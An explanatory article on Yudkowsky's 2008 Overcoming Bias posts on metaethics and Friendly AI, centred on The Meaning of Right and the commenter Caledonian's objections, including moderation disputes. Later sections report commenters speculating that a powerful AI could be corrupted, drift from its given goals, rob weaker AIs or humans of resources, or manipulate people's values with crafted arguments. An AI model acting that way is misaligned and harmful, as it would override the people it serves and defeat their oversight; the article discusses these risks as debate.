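# Caledonian's objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's metaethics and Friendly AI posts on Overcoming Bias

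## What Yudkowsky argued about morality in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, spent much of the summer of 2008 writing about metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. He took up the subject because he wanted to build what he called a Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are designed to make its effects good for humanity, and anyone who tries to do that has to say what "good" refers to. He published the work as a long series of blog posts with open comment threads, where a reader who wrote under the name Caledonian repeatedly challenged it.

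### The blog and its threads

The blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Comments had no threaded replies in 2008, so readers answering someone had to name the person or quote their words. A sidebar listed the ten most recent comments. In July 2008, in *2 of 10 not 3 total*, Yudkowsky corrected some readers' belief that the site limited them to three comments per thread. He asked that one person usually hold no more than two of the ten places in the sidebar, so that nobody dominated the discussion.

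In early March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog, and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Scott Alexander, an early regular there, gives the date as about 5 March in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*. The posts kept their old comments, and readers on the new site went on replying for years, so a thread that began in 2008 may now include replies from a decade later.

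Yudkowsky presented *The Meaning of Right*, posted on 29 July 2008, as the culmination of the series. Caledonian disputed its theory in the comments. Other readers replied to Caledonian by name, and some also objected to Caledonian's manner. One of them mentioned that Caledonian kept a blog.

### From outcomes back to actions

Yudkowsky starts *The Meaning of Right* with a train heading toward a child on the tracks and a switch that would stop the train. If flipping the switch is right, so is tugging on a string attached to it, and so is pressing a button that tugs the string. "Should" passes back from the outcome to the actions that cause it. He then asks whether anyone could hold a morality in which saving the child was right, flipping the switch wrong, pulling the string right and pressing the button wrong. When he was younger, he was ready to doubt that human life or happiness had any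 value, but it never occurred to him to doubt that "should" passes back in this way. He thinks duty-based ethics relies on this too, since a person with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby raised a hard case, in which the only way to press the button is to shoot someone who will fall on it. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness also flows back from the shooting, and outweighs the rightness that flows back from the rescue. Toby objected that philosophers do not usually treat rightness and wrongness as quantities that can be added. If goodness is the quantity to add, Toby argued, one may as well total it for each available course of action and pick the best, without saying that anything flows backward. This seems a fair correction, but it does little to weaken the theory, because the later steps require only that the value of pressing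 a button comes from something other than the button.

Yudkowsky asked what ultimately justifies an action. Someone should press a button to stop a train so that a child lives, but why should the child live? A person who stops asking too soon is open to what Yudkowsky calls a moral mugging: you should give me your wallet, because then I will have your money, and I should have your money. Citing a general rule ("it is better for any child to live than to die") only raises the same question about the rule, and an endless chain of further consequences would leave open why that chain and not another. The questions therefore end at terminal values, which people value for themselves and not for what they lead to.

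People argue about terminal values too. Slaves' lives once counted for nothing to those who enslaved them. Later they did count, and many people now say that the enslavers were mistaken. Yudkowsky wants to keep calling them mistaken without concluding that, because our ancestors were so wrong, we may know nothing about morality. He asks anyone tempted by that conclusion how they know that the whole of morality is not "do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who rejects that suggestion is already using some knowledge of what morality is.

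### A fact that a mind computes

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky then illustrates the mechanism behind moral argument with a simple planning program whose job is to save children's lives. The program works forward from its available actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also works backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. This second mark corresponds to "should". Where the two sets of marks meet, the program has a plan and carries it out.

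Whether jumping in the air would earn that mark depends on a fact about how the world is and a logical fact about whether the backward search, given such a world, marks the jump. The answer stays the same even if the program never jumps and saves the child by stamping its left foot instead. Yudkowsky argued that human "should" is how a much richer search of this kind feels to the person whose brain is running it, and that the action has no extra physical property.

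Many people take that as bad news, because a label that the brain puts on seems to describe nothing outside the brain. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy from arithmetic. He imagines a mind that cannot count but automatically sees every group of objects as having one of five qualities, which are the remainders on division by 5. Shown 17 objects, it sees the same quality that it sees in a group of 2, because 17 is three fives and 2 left over. The mind would be right to report that the 17 objects have this quality, though wrong to suppose that the quality sits in the objects the way electric charge does. The remainder is 2, and anyone who says 3 has made an error. The mind could even discover, for instance, that groups whose number ends in 7 have the same quality as a pair.

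The example shows that a property can depend on a computation and still be a matter of fact. But it favors Yudkowsky's case, because division by 5 has a short rule that gives everybody the same result, and nobody has such a rule for "right". Yudkowsky requires the computation to be stable, and he grants that the moral one is stable only "more or less".

### The big computation and the pill

For the child-saving program, "should" stands only for leading to the child's survival. Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that for a human being, the word stands for an enormous computation. It includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was served, and much else, along with the arguments that would change a person's values if the person heard them. People can be wrong about morality because their present values only approximate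 the values they would hold after hearing all the arguments. They use the computation all day without mentioning it, but they cannot write it out because it is too large and they cannot see it, any more than they can list their own neurons.

Yudkowsky uses this to answer a well-known puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that whatever natural property someone offers as the definition of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" are two names for one computation, which nobody can spell out. The question feels open because neither name shows what the computation contains, but if both were written out in full, the question would be whether A is A.

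The claim that most readers stumbled over is that "right" is a one-place function. Yudkowsky had introduced the term a month earlier, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, with the pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. An artist named Fred sees nothing odd in this: the monster can surely tell that women have soft skin and not slimy scales. Fred has left out the admirer. Sexiness as people ordinarily find it is a two-place function, which needs both an admirer and a thing admired before it yields a value:

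Sexiness(admirer, entity) → a number from zero up

Fred treats sexiness as though it depended only on the entity. However, one can legitimately get a one-place function by holding one admirer's taste fixed. The resulting function takes only the entity as input, and Yudkowsky labels it Sexiness_20934 to show that it is one among very many.

He treats "right" in this second way. A two-place "right" would take a person and an act, and judge the act by that person's standard. His one-place "right" takes only the act and judges it by a single fixed standard. Suppose that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Under the two-place "right", killing would become right when judged by the drugged man's standard. Under the one-place "right", killing would still be wrong, because the fixed standard considers whether people are killed and whether they control their own lives, not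 the state of the drugged man's brain. He might well go out and kill, and he might call it right, but Yudkowsky says that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions. Similarly, if a drug made the counting mind see 17 objects as a remainder of 3, the remainder would still be 2.

This explains, without any moral law outside human minds, most people's conviction that wanting to do a terrible thing, or even believing it right, would not make it right. One commenter, who knew the idea from programming languages, objected that the one-place function still depends on the person whose standard was fixed at the start, and concluded that the result is a subjective morality. Yudkowsky held that the brain determines which computation the word refers to, but that the result of the computation is then as independent of the brain as a sum is. Both descriptions can be true. The pill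 example deals with one speaker whose wants change, and it does not show how two speakers with different standards could settle a disagreement.

### What the theory gives up

After the first comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky added a passage telling readers who hoped for moral arguments that would persuade every possible mind that he could not supply them. He thinks no such universally compelling argument exists, because the range of possible minds is too wide. His stock example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. It could fully understand an argument against killing and have no reason to act on it. In his view, killing is still wrong when the maximizer does it, but the maximizer is not choosing by right and wrong.

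Yudkowsky is more hopeful about human beings. People have broadly the same evolved brain and share habits of argument, such as a liking for symmetry. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each a third. If one is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, Yudkowsky holds that fairness still means a third each, though the other two may have to fall back on bargaining. For everyone else, he conjectures that two people in a heated moral dispute might disagree much less if both knew all the facts and had a million years to think. "Or it might not," he adds. He therefore doesn't prove that humans share one big computation, but he assumes it in the passage on Moore's puzzle, where he treats "right" when you say it and "that big function" when he says it as referring to the same thing.

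### Why a Friendly AI programmer needs a theory of "right"

Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that the theory changes very little for most people, who can go back to their moral arguments with the same values and reasons as before. A Friendly AI programmer cannot, because they have to make a physical system outside their own head do what is right. Two people arguing about a pie can leave "fair" undefined and rely on each other's sense of it, but a machine has no such sense unless somebody builds it in. The pill example shows why the choice matters, because a machine with the goal of doing whatever people currently judge right, on the two-place pattern, could meet that goal by altering the people.

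Nobody can write out the big computation, so the programmer cannot type it in. Yudkowsky's alternative is extrapolated volition, meaning what a person or humanity would want with more knowledge and more time to think. The machine would have to work this out from the people themselves. In 2004 he had proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), and commenters on the 2008 post brought it up as the obvious way to approximate "right". One commenter took the plan to be an AI that would emulate a better-informed version of Yudkowsky's own mind. Yudkowsky replied that the latest version covered the whole human species, not just the programmers, and that the extrapolation was more complicated than "if you knew more".

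Another reader asked whether such a procedure would lead a father to give up his people's custom of cutting girls' genitals. Yudkowsky answered that one should at least imagine the father knowing the different lives his daughter might lead as fully as if he had lived them. A commenter objected that women who have been cut often cut others. Someone in the thread replied that these women don't know the difference between the two lives either. That is true, but it leaves open what they would want if they did.

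A commenter named Marcello raised a more general difficulty. A person's final values might depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, or on their mood at the time, and then there would be no single answer for the machine to find, even for one person. Yudkowsky's definition had allowed for this in a qualifying clause, which said that present values approximate the ideal "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". One suggestion in the thread was to have the AI act where the extrapolation is coherent and hold back elsewhere. Others asked what would happen if it was hardly ever coherent, and whether holding back was even possible for an AI that powerful.

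## The objection that "right" was given no standard

In the thread under *The Meaning of Right*, Caledonian compared the theory to a perpetual motion machine, something people had been failing to build for centuries. The complaint was that the post contained "not a single operational definition", only unstated assumptions and the conclusions its author wanted. An operational definition states what someone would do or observe to find out whether a word applies, as when a chemist defines "acid" by its effect on litmus paper. Caledonian added that Yudkowsky should have been a theologian, because he made firm pronouncements about things he could not define and held incoherent beliefs about them.

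Yudkowsky named Caledonian in his response, which establishes who wrote the comment, but he discussed only moderation and did not address the demand for a definition.

### What would count as a definition

Similar demands appear in Yudkowsky's own writing. On 6 July 2008, three weeks earlier, he had published *Is Morality Given?*, a dialogue between two characters, neither of whom speaks for him. Subhan, who thinks morality is a kind of preference, asks how a universe in which murder is wrong differs from one in which it is right, and how anyone could detect the difference by experiment. Obert, who thinks morality is independent of what anyone prefers, can say only that murder seems wrong much as the sky seems blue. In a comment on the later post, one reader quoted Yudkowsky's rule that people should keep asking which experiences their beliefs predict, and could not see that the theory of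 "right" predicted any.

*The Meaning of Right* contains a partial answer, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as a reply to Caledonian. He writes that if he tells you today was a good day, you have learned something that could turn out to be false. If you then discover that his grandmother died that day, you will suspect he was lying. So "good" carries information that observation can check. But the check works because you and he already have much the same idea of a good day. Someone without that idea would learn very little from the remark and would still need the definition Caledonian asked for.

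It is also unclear which values "right" covers. A later commenter wrote that they gave their own interests far more weight when planning than when judging what was moral, and asked how to tell which values belong to "right". Yudkowsky had said earlier in the thread that there ought to be a separate word for the interpersonal part of our values, which we expect others to share and which "does not always win out in the weighing". He noted that people often call that part "morality" as well, which would be confusing. If "right" means the outcome of the whole weighing, then keeping a lost wallet might be right for someone whose self-interest is strong enough, though most speakers would call it wrong. Caledonian's charge of vagueness seems justified here.

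In the comments on *Is Morality Given?*, readers argued at length about how much of a definition an inquiry needs before it can start. One reader, who can't be identified because no reply names them, asked for operational definitions of right and wrong, as Caledonian did three weeks later. This reader held that nobody can study a thing without at least a provisional definition of it. A commenter called Constant answered that people first defined water by pointing at it. Their early idea of water may have included clear alcohol and left out steam, and they corrected it as they learned more. Constant suggested that one could likewise list acts that people consider evil and look for what they have in common, perhaps a victim who is harmed against their will.

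The anonymous reader replied by analogy that misspelled words collected from many languages would have nothing in common, because each is misspelled by the rules of its own language and those rules conflict. Constant thought the analogy was backward, because correctly spelled words show a pattern, whereas among acts it is the evil ones that do. Constant also pointed out that nobody had told Galileo and Newton the rules before they began. The reader answered that Galileo began with exact measurements.

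Constant has the better argument about method, because sciences often start from examples and define their terms late. That helps Yudkowsky, who also starts from a clear example, the child on the tracks. But Constant never addressed a more awkward implication of the spelling analogy. A word is misspelled only by the rules of some language, so if "wrong" works like "misspelled", an act is wrong only by some set of rules, and there may be several sets.

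### Proving things about minds and persuading them

Caledonian next objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the space of possible minds is too large for any argument to persuade all of them. In the thread of *The Meaning of Right*, Caledonian pointed out that mathematicians routinely prove things about infinitely large sets by working out a set's properties and what follows from them, regardless of its size. Caledonian argued that the space of possible minds has a definition, so universal arguments about it must be possible, and that Yudkowsky lacked them only because he would not do the elementary work.

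One reader replied that Caledonian had confused talking about minds with talking to them, since mathematicians who talk about sets do not try to convince the sets. Another, Larry D'Anna, explained that "too large" was not really about size but meant that, for any argument put forward as universal, he could design a mind that it fails to convince. Both replies succeed, because a theorem can be true of every mind without every mind accepting it.

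Caledonian then switched to arguing that if the defenders were right about what Yudkowsky meant, there would be no point in looking for convincing arguments about morality. People ordinarily look only for rational arguments that will convince rational minds, Caledonian said, and anyone who insisted on persuading every possible mind would have to reject all arguments about everything, because no argument on any subject is that strong. Another reader called this ridiculous, replying that Yudkowsky had never said that looking was pointless, only that morality can be meaningful without arguments that persuade every mind. The reader also asked how Caledonian would define a "rational mind".

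Caledonian misread Yudkowsky here, but the point about other subjects is correct. Somebody could build a machine that rejects every proof in arithmetic, and the proofs would still be valid. So the existence of minds that ignore moral arguments doesn't show that morality is unreal or merely a matter of taste. Yudkowsky could accept all of this.

Caledonian's comment doesn't define "rational", the most important word in its argument, even though Caledonian had asked Yudkowsky for definitions. A machine that gets its sums wrong will usually fail at its own projects, but a paperclip maximizer can reason without error and still be unmoved by an argument against killing. To show that morality works like arithmetic, Caledonian needed a sense of "rational" that counts the maximizer's indifference as a mistake.

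### The comparison with mathematics

The best statement of the demand for a standard comes from a comment that cannot count as Caledonian's, because no reply names its writer. Yudkowsky had advised readers to do what is right to the best of their ability to weigh the arguments, and the commenter asked what "best" means there. In mathematics, the commenter argued, people who can produce only bad arguments cannot do mathematics, and nobody redefines the subject to include their arguments. But people's moral judgments contradict one another, so they cannot all come from a common set of principles. The commenter concluded that sorting the good judgments from the bad would require a standard that is not itself moral, because judging moral evaluations by moral evaluations is circular.

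Yudkowsky did not reply to this directly, but his post contains an answer. He wrote that "what counts as an argument is also built into the rightness-function", meaning the big computation that "right" stands for. His example is a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky responds that there is no general rule that people must obey their intuitions. The man should weigh his disgust against other considerations, such as that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody, and may end up rejecting it. "The best of your ability" therefore does not mean "whatever you happen to conclude", because a person can weigh arguments badly by ignoring a fact or leaving out a consideration that they would accept on reflection.

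The reasoning is still circular, though in a larger circle, because the considerations that defeat the man's disgust are also his own. This leaves the possibility that all his values, fully examined, would support the disgust. In a later post, *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky denies that a set of values becomes right by being consistent with itself. He describes the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who devote their lives to building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. However carefully they examined and refined their standards, those standards would still be about pebbles and not about what is right. He makes a similar point about induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. He says his reasoning works because it was fairly inductive from the start and that the ability to examine itself would not have been enough, though he admits that he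 says this as an inductive reasoner.

Yudkowsky denies that his definition of "right" is circular, because the word refers to particular things such as survival, happiness and justice, and a creature can be self-consistent without valuing any of them. He accepts that the justification is circular, since people can examine their values only by using their values. He calls this a strange loop and thinks it is unavoidable. He compares it to modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer B from A and "if A then B", because any argument meant to persuade someone who rejected that rule would have to use it.

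Mathematicians also judge mathematical reasoning by mathematical reasoning, so the anonymous commenter's ban on judging a subject from inside would rule out mathematics along with morality. Paul Gowder, another reader, had asked under *Is Morality Given?* whether Subhan's scepticism about morality leads to scepticism about everything, since some possible minds do logic and weigh evidence differently.

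The reply to Gowder points to a real difference between logic and morality. Most minds that do logic differently would do worse at whatever they were trying to do, and would die out. A commenter addressed as Robin said in the same thread that mathematicians can eliminate a false idea by finding a contradiction, and scientists by finding a conflicting result, but "we have nothing remotely similar in morals". That is too strong, since people do catch one another in moral inconsistencies, but a consistent morality can still be bad, and no experiment will show that it is.

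A thought experiment from the comment thread of *The Meaning of Right* illustrates the contrast. Magic rewrites large parts of everyone's brain overnight and changes all the records to match. If people now believed that 2 + 2 = 5, they would soon discover the error because their bridges would fall down, but no such failure would reveal a change in their values. The old computation would still exist as an abstract object, but nobody could recover it.

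Mathematicians also have written rules, so two who disagree about a proof can check it line by line until they find the disputed step. Yudkowsky offers no such procedure for morality, and he acknowledges that his theory cannot settle a debate "unless you can build a Friendly AI". The anonymous commenter was therefore correct that people have no equivalent of a proof for settling disagreements about what is right, though wrong to require a standard from outside morality.

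### Why this computation and not another?

Some readers did not want a better standard. A commenter called TGGP wrote under *The Meaning of Right* that he and many others denied "ANY MORAL IMPERATIVE WHATSOEVER". He asked whether Yudkowsky's child-saving program should weigh the length of a life or its quality, and whether it should count fetuses. The program would have to decide some of these questions, and TGGP held that no fact would make its decision correct. He thought there was nothing to define, whereas Caledonian thought that somebody who defined the terms could make real arguments about morality, and blamed Yudkowsky for not trying.

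Yudkowsky had warned in the post against concluding that everything has a value of zero, and joked about people who take up black clothes and gloomy poetry. TGGP answered that none of the sceptics in the thread thought that way, and that he himself did as he chose and needed no justification.

His better argument was against the idea that a person's true values are the ones they would hold after hearing every argument. He said that human brains did not evolve to take in unlimited argument and might go badly astray, as a program may crash on extreme input. If a computer proved that he would end up devoting his life to cleaning outhouses, he would not defer to that version of himself: "He's not in charge, I am." He also doubted that moral argument changes people as much as Yudkowsky's talk of moral progress suggests, since the movement against slavery never converted Aristotle.

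One can answer that TGGP's refusal is itself a reaction to an argument, and that a good extrapolation would take the refusal into account. But the outcome then depends on what counts as a good extrapolation, which Yudkowsky's post does not specify.

Many more readers accepted that "right" might name a definite computation but asked why it should be Yudkowsky's. The comments that can be credited to Caledonian include a remark about asserting desired conclusions, which comes close to this complaint, but they do not develop it. Andy Wood asked on what basis any person or group could claim to be closer to the one-place function, the single fixed standard by which Yudkowsky judges acts. Another commenter wrote out a rival computation, attributed to God, which added up submission, the oppression of women and the conquest of heathens. Allan granted that Morality_8472 gives definite answers but asked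 why we should choose it over Morality_11283.

Yudkowsky answered Allan, "You just used the word 'should'." He asked what the word meant in Allan's question if it did not already refer to some morality, and how anyone could choose between moralities without already having one. This refutes the idea that people could choose a set of values without already holding any, but it doesn't settle whether Allan and Yudkowsky use "should" to refer to the same thing. Someone later replied that the word could mean "whatever is rationally preferable", judged by norms of reasoning that favor no morality, though a flawless reasoner who wants only paperclips appears to satisfy those norms too.

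Allan thought that morality might have an objective foundation even if it could never persuade a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky asked in what further sense such a morality would be objective. Allan replied that for any objective fact there are presumably minds that could never be convinced of it. Caledonian had made the same point about arguments in general. The point is correct, and it shows that an objective morality is possible, but it doesn't show what would make one true.

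The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer when both parties are human. A later commenter imagined Bob and Sally, who are fully rational and know all the relevant facts. Bob's standard is ultimately to satisfy as many preferences as possible, while Sally's is to follow rules that every rational agent could will. Each therefore has a different one-place function. To count two people as disagreeing about what is right, the theory depends on Yudkowsky's conjecture that their standards would largely converge.

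If the conjecture fails, the spelling analogy applies. A Briton who says "colour" is spelled correctly and an American who says it is not are each right about their own rules, and they have no further fact to argue over. Bob and Sally would be in the same position if they disagreed about killing one person to save five. They could bargain or fight, but neither would be mistaken, although most people who argue about such a case believe that someone is.

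A commenter addressed as Richard raised a related worry and argued for the comparison with theology, which Caledonian had made only as a jibe. He imagined a giant stone tablet listing the verdict of Yudkowsky's ideal function on every possible situation. Richard argued that we would have to follow the tablet whenever it conflicted with our own judgment, so Yudkowsky had rediscovered the doctrine that morality is the will of God and put a stone in God's place. He added that nobody would notice if the modern world had distorted everyone's moral sense in the same direction.

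Another reader replied that the tablet is nothing like a god, because its contents depend on Yudkowsky's own mind, being the conclusions he would reach with full information and perfect reasoning. This is a good answer to the comparison, but it shows that Yudkowsky's theory rules out a possibility raised in *Is Morality Given?*. Subhan asks there whether human beings might be irrevocably mistaken about morality, unable to see the truth however long they thought, and Obert guesses that they might. On Yudkowsky's theory, a slaveholder can be mistaken, because some arguments would have changed his mind. But nobody can be mistaken in the values that would survive every argument, because those values are what the person's word "right" refers to.

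## Objections to Friendly AI, and how the exchanges went

Caledonian's comments under *The Meaning of Right* are mostly about definitions and arguments. Caledonian addressed Yudkowsky's larger project only at the end of the comment on infinitely large sets, accusing him of making up names for ill-defined ideas and then acting as though he had made a breakthrough. Caledonian added that if Yudkowsky really wanted to contribute to humanity's future, he should take a "good, hard look" at his other motivations and at the gap between his goals and his accomplishments.

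Caledonian didn't name the other motivations or identify a fault in the plan for a Friendly AI, and a vain person can still produce a sound design. An anonymous commenter made the complaint about accomplishment more specific. In a 2004 eulogy, Yudkowsky had quoted a man whose response to the death was "We shall have to work faster", and had written that only similar condolences were welcome. Four years later, the commenter said, the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, was spending all its time on "somewhat brilliant and very entertaining writing". The commenter's criticism of the institute's priorities was fair, though Yudkowsky regarded the writing as groundwork for the AI.

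A reader called Lara thought the question about motives deserved an answer. Lara wrote that people who study bias should also consider the biases of "our beloved leader", since he might be clever enough to lead them all off a cliff. Lara later quoted a passage from neurosurgeon Frank Vertosick's memoir, *When the Air Hits Your Brain*, about a surgeon who could leave a patient paralyzed in the morning and spend the evening fretting over a golf shot. Lara concluded that people with power over the future might need absolute checks on their actions.

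Nick Tarleton, another reader, replied to Lara that Caledonian's passage was "a near-pure insult hinting at, but not giving, actual arguments". That is accurate, but Lara had now supplied an argument, which Tarleton answered. He said that surgeons and dictators make life-and-death decisions while they hold power, whereas someone building an AI has no such power until the machine is finished and loses control of it soon afterward. He also expected several programmers to work on it, which would make deliberate evil less likely. Someone replied that a greater danger than deliberate evil was that well-meaning designers would build something that behaved in ways they had not anticipated, since nobody sees themselves as the villain. Tarleton's answer does little to address that danger, because the builders have their greatest influence when they choose the machine's goals.

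### Whose values would the machine have?

A commenter called Unknown argued that Yudkowsky's theory morally obliged everyone to stop him from programming an AI. Unknown said that under the theory, Yudkowsky must make his AI carry out his personal morality. Unknown added that the computation in Yudkowsky's brain could not be exactly the same as the one in anyone else's, so his AI would be immoral by everyone else's standard.

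Yudkowsky asked Unknown whether he seemed like someone who would do something so awful just because he was "morally obliged" to, and said he could be "nice in defiance of morality itself". He then admitted that this meant he disagreed with Unknown about what his own obligations were. He suggested that Unknown look for a kind of moral obligation that does not automatically require people to take over the world. This reply answers half of the objection, because Yudkowsky's list of values includes people being in control of their own lives, and so his morality could forbid him to impose it on them.

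The other half of the objection was that people's standards differ. Sebastian Hagen agreed that his "right" was probably not quite the same function as Yudkowsky's, but he saw no real chance that others would accept an AI serving only his own. He preferred a tolerable compromise to the destruction of civilization by an AI with entirely alien goals. Another reader guessed that Yudkowsky's morality was within about one percent of their own. A third pointed out that even if two people's standards agreed to 42 decimal places, a difference in the 43rd could cause a lot of suffering when multiplied across a large enough future.

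Unknown evidently soon had second thoughts, writing in a follow-up comment that everyone's computation might give the same result after all. In a later comment, Unknown explained that people's moralities also contain terms in favor of compromise. That may be true of many people, but someone whose morality treats compromise with wrongdoing as wrong would not be won over this way.

### Would power corrupt an AI?

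TGGP, who denied any moral obligations existed, said he was close to Unknown's position because he trusted no human being with too much power. A general AI was supposed to have more power than any despot in history, and he asked whether he was meant to rely on "the essential goodness within Eliezer's heart". He also distrusted the tyranny of the majority, so giving everyone a say in the AI's goals would not have reassured him.

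Constant wrote that power corrupts and worried that it would corrupt the AI itself. An AI might in theory resist, but Constant would not bet on it and doubted that only humans have this weakness. Because people keep one another in check, Constant suggested creating many self-improving AIs that would do the same.

One reply, addressed to Constant by name, was that corruptibility is a complex product of evolution. The argument was that even the best people have half-conscious selfish motives that tend to come out when they gain power, but an AI with a clean, intelligently designed goal system would have none. Hagen made the same argument, though he first attributed Constant's words to Unknown and later apologized to Constant. He said that a tendency produced by human evolution is little evidence about minds with a completely different design. Neither reply was to Caledonian, and none of the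 comments that can be credited to Caledonian are part of this dispute.

A commenter, whom no reply names, then asked what "corrupted" could mean here. The commenter checked the dictionary definitions and concluded that most could not apply to an AI and that the rest referred to changes in morality. The question helps distinguish two dangers that the word "corruption" covers. An AI might start with good goals and lose them, or it might have bad goals all along and act on them once it was strong enough.

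Constant's next argument applied even to an unselfish AI. Constant said that morality is a compromise between people whose wants conflict, much as property rights are useful only because two people may want the same thing. Somebody with enough power no longer needs to compromise, and any AI that acts has preferences, which may conflict with ours. Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, killed millions even though he may have wanted nothing for himself.

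In reply, a reader asked whether Constant would organize fights to the death for pleasure if there were no risk of punishment. The reader's point was that people who care about others still care when they no longer need their cooperation. Constant answered that voters, who also face no retaliation, regularly vote to take things from others that they would never take in person. This shows that impunity makes people behave worse, but the question was about machines.

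Another reader said it was unclear how an AI that started without preferences hostile to people would later acquire them. Constant replied that babies have no preference between Bach and Beethoven, yet adults develop one. Hagen did not know whether such changes reached people's terminal values, but he agreed that a Friendly AI must not change its terminal values unpredictably. He said that preventing this in a self-modifying machine was one of the problems its builders had to solve. So the argument from evolution refutes the claim that power corrupts every mind, but it doesn't show that a powerful AI would keep the goals it was given.

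Hagen also opposed a society of AIs. Two AIs could differ in ability far more than any two people do, and the stronger might gain nothing by cooperating. The AIs might also agree to divide up the matter that humans were using. Someone objected on the basis of comparative advantage, the economic principle that Bob can gain by trading with Bill even if Bob is better at everything. The reply was that Bob might do better still by defeating Bill, taking his resources and using them to build an obedient replacement that worked better. Comparative advantage only shows that Bob gains more by trading with Bill than by leaving him alone, so it doesn't rule out that Bob would gain even more by robbing him.

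### Extrapolating the whole species

An anonymous commenter took up Hagen's remark about differently designed minds and supposed that the AI would copy Yudkowsky's own mind. Such an AI might inherit the tendency that Hagen had called a human peculiarity. Yudkowsky replied that the latest plan covered the whole human species, and added, "I am neither evil nor stupid." He presumably meant the plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which he had presented as an update on the objective of Friendly AI, joking that it would be out of date within weeks.

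Including the whole species protects against one programmer's peculiar values, but not against a fault that all humans share. The better defense is that the AI would work out what people want on reflection, so it need not copy their impulses. Most people who know that power corrupts would presumably not want a machine to be corruptible too. This defense requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes correctly, and several commenters doubted that it would.

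The commenter who had written out a computation on God's behalf predicted that CEV would produce something much like it, because it was closer than Yudkowsky's computation to the beliefs of the world's six billion people. Another reader, who thought God was imaginary, had already said that CEV would first correct people's false beliefs, including belief in God, and then work out what they would want. This answers the prediction only where people's values rest on factual mistakes.

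TGGP objected by citing Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from economics. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into one group ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. A reader replied that the problem arises because rankings omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. An AI reading people's extrapolated wishes could use that information, and nobody could mislead it by voting tactically. But it would still need a way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. A commenter proposed giving everyone a budget of "morality dollars" to spend on outcomes, but acknowledged that this left the same problem, because somebody would have to decide how much each person received.

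In a later exchange, a commenter addressed as Wei took up Marcello's worry that a person's final values might depend on the order in which they heard arguments. Suppose a hostile superintelligence composed an argument that made you adopt some morality and ignore every argument against it. If it could do the same to someone else with a different morality, human values might not converge. Someone objected that most people would not want to be turned into paperclips, and the reply was that they had not yet heard the argument that would make them want it.

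About a decade after the original post, another reader accepted that different extrapolations could produce different results. The reader imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living together and deciding by a large majority what an AI should do. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to different decisions, but the reader would be fairly happy with a version picked at random, and certainly happier than with an AI that made paperclips. This seems the most reasonable reply to the problem of order, though it gives up the idea that there is one right answer for the machine to find.

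### How Yudkowsky and others treated Caledonian

Yudkowsky answered the substance of the comments by Unknown, Toby and Allan. He responded to Caledonian by name only once, to announce that in future he would "just delete the content-free parts of Caledonian's posts". He said that many readers seemed to prefer this to a ban, but that the other comments on the blog were too good for him to let Caledonian "go on throwing up" on it.

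Labels reading "THIS WOULD GET DELETED" mark text in the two comments that Caledonian had posted by then. Yudkowsky presumably added them, because his announcement refers to the parts "above" as examples. They date from the original discussion, since Lara copied them when quoting Caledonian. In the first comment, the labels enclose everything, including the complaint that the post had no operational definition. Under the announced policy, Yudkowsky would have deleted that complaint, which was rude but had content, along with the insults. In the second comment, the labels enclose only the attack on Yudkowsky's effort and motives, and leave out the argument about infinite sets.

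A later comment by Caledonian has a different label, "MISREPRESENTATION", around the suggestion that Yudkowsky saw no point in looking for convincing moral arguments. The label is fair, because Yudkowsky had not said that. Labeling is also better than deletion, since readers can see both the claim and the objection to it. All the labeled passages are still in the thread.

Other readers disagreed about Caledonian. One wrote that Caledonian was the only person with "the right idea" about the blog. This reader expected to miss Caledonian's comments and didn't have the energy to fight such "intellectual vomit" every day. Another told Caledonian that nobody else so regularly chose to read statements as stupid when they could be read as sensible. This second reader found Caledonian articulate and intelligent on Caledonian's own blog, and asked why Caledonian attacked straw men on Overcoming Bias.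 The criticism fits what Caledonian wrote about universally compelling arguments, but not the request for a definition. Someone else later asked whether "Operational definitions!" had been Caledonian's entire philosophy.

### Thersites and Agamemnon

After the announcement, an anonymous commenter wrote "I can't help myself", equated Caledonian with Thersites and Yudkowsky with Agamemnon, and filled the rest of the comment with lines from Alexander Pope's translation of the *Iliad*. Lara had already asked, in the comment about the surgeon, what becomes of a group whose leader is both Achilles and Agamemnon.

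The lines come from the second book. Agamemnon, who commands the Greeks, has taken a captive woman from Achilles, their best fighter, and Achilles has withdrawn from the war. Agamemnon then tests his troops by proposing that they go home, and they run for the ships. Odysseus gets them back to the assembly, where everyone sits down quietly except Thersites.

The comment's first lines describe Thersites as a loud, shameless man who enjoys mocking kings. He then complains that the army has to put up with Agamemnon's pride and lust, and urges the Greeks to sail home without him. He says that Agamemnon robbed Achilles of a prize the whole army had given him, and that if Achilles had resented this as he should, Agamemnon would no longer be a tyrant. The comment ends with Odysseus calling Thersites a slave, telling him that "the man who acts the least, upbraids the most", and threatening to have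 him whipped. In the poem, Odysseus then beats Thersites until he cries, and the soldiers laugh.

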